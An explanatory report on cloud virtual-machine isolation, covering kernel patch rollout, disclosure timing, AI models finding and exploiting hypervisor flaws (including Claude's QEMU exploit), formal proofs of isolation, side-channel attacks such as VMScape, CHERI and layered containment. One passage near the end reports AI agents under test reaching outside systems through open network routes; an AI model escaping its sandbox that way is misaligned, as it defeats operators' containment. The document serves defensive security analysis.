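Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and cautions that this doesn't mean many people have installed it. For a flaw in a host's kernel, most of the work comes after the release.

PwnEscape shows why repair takes time. Vercel announced its challenge in August 2026, and the flaw became public in October. The faulty code had been in Linux since 2008, so nearly every kernel version still in use needed the fix. Kernel developers write a fix for the current version first, then adapt it for the older versions they maintain. Each Linux distribution adds the fix to its own kernel package, which may differ from all of those versions, and tests the result. Companies that ran their own hosts had to wait for a package or build a fixed kernel themselves.

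The fix for the QEMU flaw that Claude exploited had been public for 169 days, but Ubuntu still listed two releases as vulnerable. One of those listings may be wrong.

Installing the package doesn't protect a host until it restarts, because the old kernel keeps running. A restart ends every guest still on the host, so many providers first move the guests elsewhere by live migration. The monitor copies a guest's memory to another host while the guest runs, then copies whatever the guest has changed in the meantime. When little is left to copy, it briefly pauses the guest, transfers the rest along with the processor state, and resumes the guest on the new host. The empty machine can then restart with the repaired kernel. For operators of short-lived guests, it is simpler to send new work elsewhere and wait for the existing guests to finish.

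Some invented numbers give an idea of the effort. Suppose that an operator has 1,000 hosts and enough spare capacity to empty 20 at a time, and that each group takes half an hour to empty, restart and check:

1,000 ÷ 20 × 0.5 = 25 hours

An operator can easily manage that once or twice a year. But *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes a warning that companies might have to restart servers weekly. At that rate, this operator would spend about 15 per cent of each week moving guests, and any guest that can't migrate would be interrupted every week.

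Live patching avoids some restarts by replacing a faulty function in a running kernel. Someone has to prepare and test a patch for each kernel version, and live patching is unsuitable for repairs that change how the kernel arranges its data.

Operators can also reduce the number of urgent repairs by switching off nested virtualization. A provider that offered it on AMD hosts needed fixes for Januscape, Zapscape, PwnEscape and Yomtov's flaw within about five months. A provider that had switched it off was exposed only to PwnEscape and could install the other fixes at its next planned restart.

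A public fix can show attackers the flaw it repairs, and defenders now have less time to install it before attackers exploit that flaw. In a talk reported in the same article, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said that kernel developers used to ask distributions to upgrade without explaining why, and most of the time nobody worked out what they had fixed. In a recent case, a blog post explained the security implications of a fix within three hours. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

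After two months of work on the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process to give the people who must act an earlier start. Maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having models look for ways around it. They then tell selected distributors and hosting providers, who can adapt the fix to older versions before it becomes public. Governments learn of the flaw next, followed by a wider group of operators. After release, the responders keep helping with installation.

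For a kernel flaw, this could allow much of the packaging and testing to happen before the three-hour clock starts. It also means more people know about an unrepaired flaw, and Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's own warning that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." Adel Ka, for example, quickly rediscovered PwnEscape from a one-word hint. The maintainers would choose who hears early, so a small company that runs its own hosts may still learn of the flaw only when attackers do.

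### Whether discovery favours defenders

OpenAI expects wider access to capable models to help defenders more than attackers. It reasons that models make flaws faster and easier to find, rank and fix, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). This favours defenders because an attacker benefits from a flaw only while it stays open, but a developer who repairs it removes it for everyone. Developers can also search new code before they release it, when no attacker can use it yet.

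Repair would then have to take almost as little work as discovery. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) sets the goal of patching "at machine speed", and in the October search the model wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI believes such patches can be correct if human experts guide the revisions. But a patch can also introduce a new flaw. While fixing something else, KVM's developers created the flaw that Yomtov found. If only 1 per cent of the 948 patches did the same, the kernel would gain about nine new flaws.

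The Atlantic Council argues that there are already more reports than anyone can sort. It expects efforts that focus on finding and disclosing flaws to fail if they neglect the projects that have to respond. The number of flaws disclosed across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). An attacker needs only one flaw that works on an unrepaired host.

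The outcome depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers get models capable of finding them. OpenAI said openly available models were only a few months behind the most capable ones in cyber skills. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch more than five months later. If these numbers are typical, attackers will often have a model that can find a flaw before users of the affected software have a fix. OpenAI's 61 fixes in ten days suggest that well-staffed projects can move much faster, at least for the most serious flaws.

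To show that discovery helps them in the long run, defenders would need evidence that the number of flaws is falling. A rising number of repairs is not enough, because developers also add flaws. A good test would run the same model with the same budget on each new kernel release, since a stronger model might find more flaws even in improving code. If the model found 948 flaws in one release, 500 in the next and 200 in the one after, developers would be removing the flaws it can find faster than they add them. Defenders would also have to show that fixes reach running hosts before attackers find the flaws on their own.

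A growing backlog isn't enough to show that repair can't keep up, because many entries concern obsolete drivers, and developers sometimes deal with those by deleting the code. Stronger evidence would be a rising number of attacks that use flaws already reported but not yet fixed, or flaws whose fixes haven't been installed. PwnEscape had every property that should produce such attacks, including cheap discovery and a fix that was slow to reach hosts, yet by the end of October nobody had publicly reported an attack that used it.

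In the short term the evidence favours the pessimists, because models have made finding flaws much faster while restarting a thousand hosts takes as long as it did before. For virtual machine hosts the longer term looks better than for Linux as a whole, since a guest reaches far less code than a local user does. KVM had about 120,000 lines when the *Firecracker* paper appeared. At the cost per line of OpenAI's October search, a search of that much code would cost about $52,000:

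$1,213,430 × 120,000 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ $52,000

Searching the host's network and storage code would add to this price, and KVM's rules for nested guests are harder to analyse than most code. Even at several times the price, a cloud provider could repeat the search for every kernel release before installing that release on its hosts.

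## By December 2026: proof, added layers and separate machines as grounds for trust

A provider that has a model search its kernel for flaws before every release will sometimes find none. That result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

### What it means when a search finds nothing

Suppose that there is an even chance that a component contains an exploitable flaw, and that a search finds such a flaw 90 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the component has a flaw falls to about 9 per cent:

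(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If the search finds such a flaw only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still 41 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

Experts and fuzzers had examined FFmpeg and the Linux kernel for years without finding the flaws that models helped to find in 2026. Those discoveries showed that the earlier searches had missed more than people assumed, although the code itself was no worse than before. In this example, anyone who relied on the old searches should have raised their estimate from 9 per cent towards 41 per cent.

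Container software is a similar case. In *Bulkhead*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for one type of error, in which a privileged program on the host follows a file path that a container controls. People had reported 47 such flaws over the previous decade. The team searched 82 code repositories and found 20 more, in 18 projects, and confirmed each by running an attack in isolation. Some of these projects could have cited a clean record before the search, mostly because people had done little to look for such flaws.

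A report of an unsuccessful search therefore has to let readers judge how likely the search was to succeed. It should identify the code, its version and its settings, because a test of KVM with nesting switched off would not reach the code that contained Januscape. It should also name the model, because a stronger one may find far more, as happened in OpenAI's October search.

The amount of searching matters because a single run can easily miss a flaw. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times, and apparently only one run found the most serious flaw. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, 100 runs would find it about 10 per cent of the time, and a thousand runs would still miss it more than a third of the time.

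The most direct evidence is the recovery rate. Researchers add known flaws to a copy of the code and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 20 of 20 planted flaws, its true rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, since a search that good would find all 20 about one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Researchers could make the tests realistic by removing the fixes for Januscape and PwnEscape, but only for a model whose training data did not describe those flaws.

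*Speculative Dereferencing of Registers* (2020) describes an attack that read host memory from a KVM guest through a side channel, a leak through the processor's physical behaviour. The researchers expected a similar result on Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, but did not observe the effect there, and they analysed why. Because the method had worked on KVM, its failure on Hyper-V was some evidence that Hyper-V resisted this attack.

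Companies have also begun to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the server maker Oxide announced that it was applying Claude Mythos 5 to its whole system, from firmware to network software. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) is evidence that this search is under way, but it gives no figures for coverage, effort or recovery, so it cannot yet be used to judge what vulnerabilities remain.

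Certification is partly a more formal version of the same evidence. Google's pKVM (protected KVM) places a small hypervisor beneath Android's Linux kernel, so the kernel can't read a protected guest's memory. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had reached the top level of SESIP, a certification scheme for connected devices. At that level, a laboratory reviews the design and tries to break the product as a highly capable attacker would. The certificate is not a mathematical proof. Evaluators in such schemes judge the difficulty of an attack partly by the time and expertise it takes, and AI models reduce both. An attack that was impractical in 2025 may have become practical since, even if the product hasn't changed.

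### What a machine-checked proof of isolation states

A proof can rule out flaws that every search would miss. Engineers describe in a formal language how the code and the processor behave and what isolation means. They then argue that every possible run of the code satisfies that definition of isolation, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. NW Quantum's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that typically only a small part of a proof assistant can create a theorem. This prevents an author's mistake, or a bug in the rest of the tool, from getting a bad argument accepted as a proof.

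The usual definition of isolation is noninterference, which expresses much the same idea as Rushby's conditions for a separation kernel. Two states of the computer are indistinguishable to an observer if everything the observer can see is the same in both. Noninterference requires that they stay indistinguishable after the next step:

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates noninterference with two machines that each have one public and one private register. Both public registers contain 0, while one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one contains 1, the observer can tell them apart and learns the private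 value. A proof of noninterference shows that no step of the system can leak a private value this way.

Real guests release data on purpose, for instance when they send a packet, so the definition needs exceptions for permitted flows. A proof assistant can check that the code allows only these exceptions, but people have to decide whether they are reasonable.

A system can also leak data while reaching the correct result. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that gives a guest a page of memory. The function first writes the wrong page number into the guest's tables, then immediately replaces it with the right one. Earlier methods of proof would have accepted this because the final table is correct. But before the correction, another of the guest's processors can read the wrong page, which may hold another customer's data.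 Li and colleagues therefore track every intermediate change that another processor could see.

### Five systems and what supports them

The seL4 kernel was the landmark in this field, and verifying its roughly 9,000 lines of code took ten person-years. Li and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, the version with proofs of both correct behaviour and isolation ran on a single processor core and didn't support virtual machines. Another version had proofs for some hypervisor functions, but not for memory management.

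Li and colleagues built SeKVM, a modified KVM for ARM processors. They moved the essential protections into a core of 3,800 lines that runs with more privilege than everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. Linux still schedules guests and emulates devices, but it must go through the core for any operation that affects a guest's private memory or registers. They proved that the core protects this data even if an attacker controls Linux and QEMU.

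The proof took two person-years, after another person-year to modify KVM. Applied to the 120,000 lines of KVM itself, the same pace would give:

120,000 ÷ (3,800 ÷ 2) ≈ 63 person-years

This is one reason designers shrink the trusted code before trying to prove anything about it. SeKVM's basic operations took 17 to 28 per cent longer than KVM's, but most applications had less than 10 per cent overhead compared with running without a virtual machine.

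AWS applied the idea in a commercial cloud with its Nitro Isolation Engine, announced in December 2025 and later made standard on servers with its Graviton5 processor. The engine runs beneath AWS's Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor controls which guests are created and when they run, but only the engine can access their data. AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about.

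AWS's descriptions of the proof differ on how much it covers. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", and AWS (2026) promised "No logical errors in isolation enforcement" in its slides. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a narrower account at a theorem-proving conference in 2026. Their 330,000 lines of models and proofs covered the main operations for managing guests and only some of the code that handles failed memory accesses, but not yet PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller.

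In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only the hypervisor's isolation engine. He says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until third parties have done so, outsiders have to take AWS's word that the specifications describe what customers care about.

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents a small, verified module that protects a confidential virtual machine from the inside. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and tracks who owns each page, so that even the host can't read it. The machine therefore can't rely on the host for services such as managing keys, and the module provides them instead. While writing and verifying it, the researchers found a requirement for confidentiality that AMD's own module had left out.

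| System | What its developers have established | What they assume or leave out | Code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (as of 2021) | correct behaviour and isolation | processor, assembly code | about 9,000 lines, without virtual machines |
| SeKVM | secrecy and integrity of guest data, even with a hostile Linux | compiler, processor model; side channels left out | a 3,800-line core |
| pKVM | certification by evaluators, no proof | that real attackers have no better methods | the certified hypervisor |
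| Nitro Isolation Engine | correct behaviour, memory safety, secrecy and integrity | Rust compiler, hardware | main guest operations, not yet PCI devices or virtual interrupts |
| VeriSMo | correct behaviour, secrecy and integrity of a confidential guest | processor, cryptographic library; denial of service and physical attacks left out | one module inside the guest |

### How the proofs would have fared in 2026

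A proof that every line of KVM is correct would not have stopped an attacker from using PwnEscape to take over the host, because the error was outside KVM, in the host's IPv4 code.

SeKVM would instead limit the damage by having its core remove guests' private pages from the memory that Linux can access, so the 32 bytes that leaked with each packet could not have come from those pages. But SeKVM's network code is part of the Linux kernel, which the proof treats as hostile, so the same flaw could still give an attacker root on the host. The attacker could then stop every guest and read anything that guests had handed to Linux unencrypted.

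Whether that is enough depends on who needs protection. A customer who mainly wants to keep data from other customers would still have that protection after the escape. A company that runs untrusted code and keeps its own passwords on the host would have them exposed, because SeKVM's theorem covers only guests. The same applies to Claude's QEMU exploit, because SeKVM doesn't trust the monitor either.

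ITScape, the escape on ARM processors, exploited an error in KVM's emulation of an interrupt controller. In SeKVM this emulation belongs to the untrusted part, so the core should confine such an error. On AWS's servers, virtual interrupts are one of the areas that Chong and colleagues had yet to verify, so their proof doesn't rule out a similar flaw there. pKVM has a layout like SeKVM's and should also confine ITScape, but the evidence for that is its design and certification rather than a proof.

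Januscape and Zapscape were errors in how KVM tracks page tables. An attempt to prove that code memory-safe would have failed at the missing checks. Work on SeKVM supports this, because Li and colleagues found several similar errors while writing their proofs. When Linux assigned a guest a 2-megabyte page, an early version of SeKVM's core checked the ownership of only the first of its 512 small pages. Another error let Linux change a device's access to memory after the guest had started, much as a guest could change Firecracker's queue settings after activation. The researchers found most of these bugs when they tried to prove isolation. They had missed them when comparing the code with its specification because the specification was itself insecure.

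Formal methods could also have caught the QEMU display flaw when it entered the code. Verified functions have contracts that state what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. A contract for pixman would have required any memory supplied by the caller to be large enough for the image. When Lureau's change made QEMU supply that memory, the verifier would have rejected the change until somebody restored the overflow check.

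VeriSMo could not have prevented any of the escapes, but an attacker who took over the host would have found a confidential guest's memory encrypted.

### Proofs written by models

Language models could reduce the human work that proofs require. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a model's proof doesn't need a second model to judge it. If models did most of the work, the 63 person-years for KVM would no longer be a serious obstacle. Keeping proofs current would also take less human effort, which matters for a kernel whose code changes every day.

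AWS's accounts of the Nitro proof mention custom automation but not language models. *Bulkhead* does use one, along with a separate program called a model checker. After the language model finds a flaw in a container tool, it writes a patch, and the checker looks for any sequence of events that would still let an attacker through. If the checker finds one, the language model uses it to revise the patch. This repeats until the patch meets the stated conditions for safety and compatibility.

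Fan and colleagues give an example of why such a check is useful. Developers fixed a race between two operations in 2019, then reintroduced it in 2021 while repairing something else, and it remained until 2023. A checker that tests a condition after every change should catch that kind of regression. But this checker uses a template drawn from past flaws in file paths. It shows that a patch satisfies that template, which is much less than a proof about the whole program.

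Someone still has to decide what to prove. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may choose a property that is easy to prove but leaves out an important attack, and a proof assistant would still accept the proof. Reviewers would have to read the specification as carefully as they now read code, although the specification should be shorter than the code. The specification of SeKVM's top layer is 1,700 lines long.

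### Leaks through the processor

None of these proofs would have prevented VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025. Like Spectre, it needs no bug in the monitor.

To save time, a processor uses past jumps to guess where a program will jump next and starts to run the code there. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched may remain in its cache. After Spectre became public in 2018, manufacturers added protections to stop a guest's jumps from steering guesses in the host's kernel. The ETH researchers found that on many AMD and Intel processors, a guest's jumps could still steer guesses in the monitor.

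The guest first makes many jumps that train the processor to guess a particular address, then causes an exit. When QEMU runs, the processor wrongly guesses that address and briefly runs the code there, which loads secret data. The guest works out the data by timing its own memory accesses. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the attack read memory from an unmodified QEMU at 32 bytes a second on an AMD processor.

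At that speed, reading a gigabyte would take more than a year, but an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the researchers located and read a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

To protect against the VMSCAPE flaw, Linux now clears the processor's record of recent jumps after running a guest and before returning to the monitor. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the flaw matters even if the monitor holds no secrets, because an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use it to attack the guest's own kernel. The fix reduced network speed by up to 4.3 per cent in vhost-net tests by the Linux developer Pawan Gupta, who proposed a method with less overhead for some processors. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) treats the problem as one that existing protections can solve once Linux applies them to the monitor.

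Such protections can depend on each other. The 2020 attack on KVM worked even with the recommended defences against an older leak called Foreshadow, provided the separate defences against Spectre were off. An operator who disabled the Spectre defences to gain speed would have weakened the Foreshadow ones too.

The other approach is to stop customers from sharing hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' instances never share the caches closest to a processor core or run on the same core at the same time. That blocks leaks between customers through those parts. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) point out that confidential virtual machines don't remove the problem of side-channel leaks, because the host still schedules the guest and can watch which memory pages it uses.

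### CHERI and the pointers a program may use

Hardware can also prevent some software errors from doing harm. In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a number, the memory address, and a program can change it to any other number. CHERI, a processor design led by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces pointers with capabilities, which hold both the address and the limits of the memory it may reach. The processor checks those limits at every access.

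A program can narrow these limits but not widen them. The processor also keeps a hidden tag for each capability and clears it if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge one. Programmers can keep most existing C code. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's computer security researchers, the project has ported about six million lines of software.

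CHERI would probably have stopped Claude's escape from QEMU. QEMU set aside 512 bytes for the image, so the capability for that memory would have covered only those bytes. The first write beyond them would have crashed the monitor, and the attempt to display other memory through the VNC server would have failed in the same way.

CHERI would have helped less against the flaws in KVM. A capability for released memory still has valid limits, so preventing a use-after-free requires extra software that finds and cancels old capabilities. CHERI also protects only the virtual addresses that programs use, and operators still have to trust the software that manages page tables. In the flaw that Yomtov reported, the processor itself kept following a page table that KVM had released, and CHERI doesn't check those accesses.

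Arm built a prototype, Morello, and researchers proved that no program can gain capabilities it was not entitled to, except through the defined ways of passing control to other code. The proof took two people about 24 person-months and uncovered three errors before Arm made the chip. It covers the design of the instructions, but not the chip itself or side channels.

Morello was made for research, and later commercial work has focused on small processors for embedded devices. The ordinary x86 and ARM servers that cloud providers buy don't have CHERI, so operators will need future hardware to use it.

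### Added layers and separate machines

Most operators therefore have to combine existing measures. The last column of this table matters most, because the value of an extra barrier depends on how far it fails independently of the others, as the calculation for Madnick and Donovan's argument showed.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Failure it shares with the layer beneath |
|---|---|---|---|
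| Jailed monitor | most further attacks from a captured monitor | upkeep of its list of permitted system calls | flaws in the host kernel, which enforces the jail |
| Fewer devices | every attack through the removed code | displays, sound and other features | flaws in KVM and in the kernel's network and disk code |
| No nested virtualization | Januscape, Zapscape and Yomtov's flaw | customers can't run virtual machines inside their own | flaws in the rest of KVM |
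| One customer per host | reaching other customers' guests directly after an escape | idle processors and memory | flaws in shared firmware, storage and management systems |
| Physically separate network | contact with outside systems | online services, easy updates and remote administration | anything that people carry across, such as an infected update |

The jailed monitor requires few resources and would limit attacks like the one on QEMU, but an attacker who can already write to kernel memory may get past it. Removing devices or nested virtualization is more reliable, but it protects only against flaws in the removed parts.

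Each added layer also brings its own code. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) argues that each isolation mechanism stops only one kind of attack, so operators have to stack several, which enlarges the trusted computing base. A layer can also depend on the one below it. Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that AWS offers for sensitive work, protect their data from the customer's own server, but Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) notes that users must still assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly.

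Giving each customer a whole machine makes an escape less valuable, because the attacker may control the host but finds no other customer's guest on it. The extra cost depends mainly on how much of a server each customer needs. On servers with 64 processor cores, a customer who needs all 64 pays nothing extra, but 16 customers who need four cores each would take up 16 servers instead of sharing one.

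The benefit also depends on whose customers the operator keeps apart. Vercel rented whole machines from AWS, so an escape from Vercel's sandbox didn't put the attacker on a host with AWS's other customers. But Vercel ran code for many of its own customers on these machines, so PwnEscape still threatened those customers. A sandbox company could instead put all of one customer's guests on a host that no other customer uses. This wastes less capacity than giving every guest its own machine and still confines an escaped attacker to that customer's data.

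Separate machines still share some things. If an attacker alters a server's firmware, the change may survive until the next customer rents the machine. The provider's management system can also usually reach every host, so an attacker who gets into it doesn't need to escape a virtual machine. Other machines therefore shouldn't accept a host's commands just because they come from the internal network, which is in line with Wilhelm's advice about hosts that run untrusted guests.

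A physically separate network limits what an attacker can do after every other barrier has failed. It removes the network card's route to the outside, which most guests otherwise need, and is as hard a barrier as removing a device. In the 2026 cases in which AI agents under test reached outside systems, the cause, according to the published reports, was generally network access and configuration, not a hypervisor flaw. Better virtual machine isolation would have done little about a connection the operator had left open.

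Few services can work with no connection, so operators usually allow a small number of routes, such as one to a server that supplies software packages. That server becomes part of the boundary, like the trusted functions in Rushby's model of separate computers. An attacker can try to exploit it, or hide data in requests it is supposed to accept.
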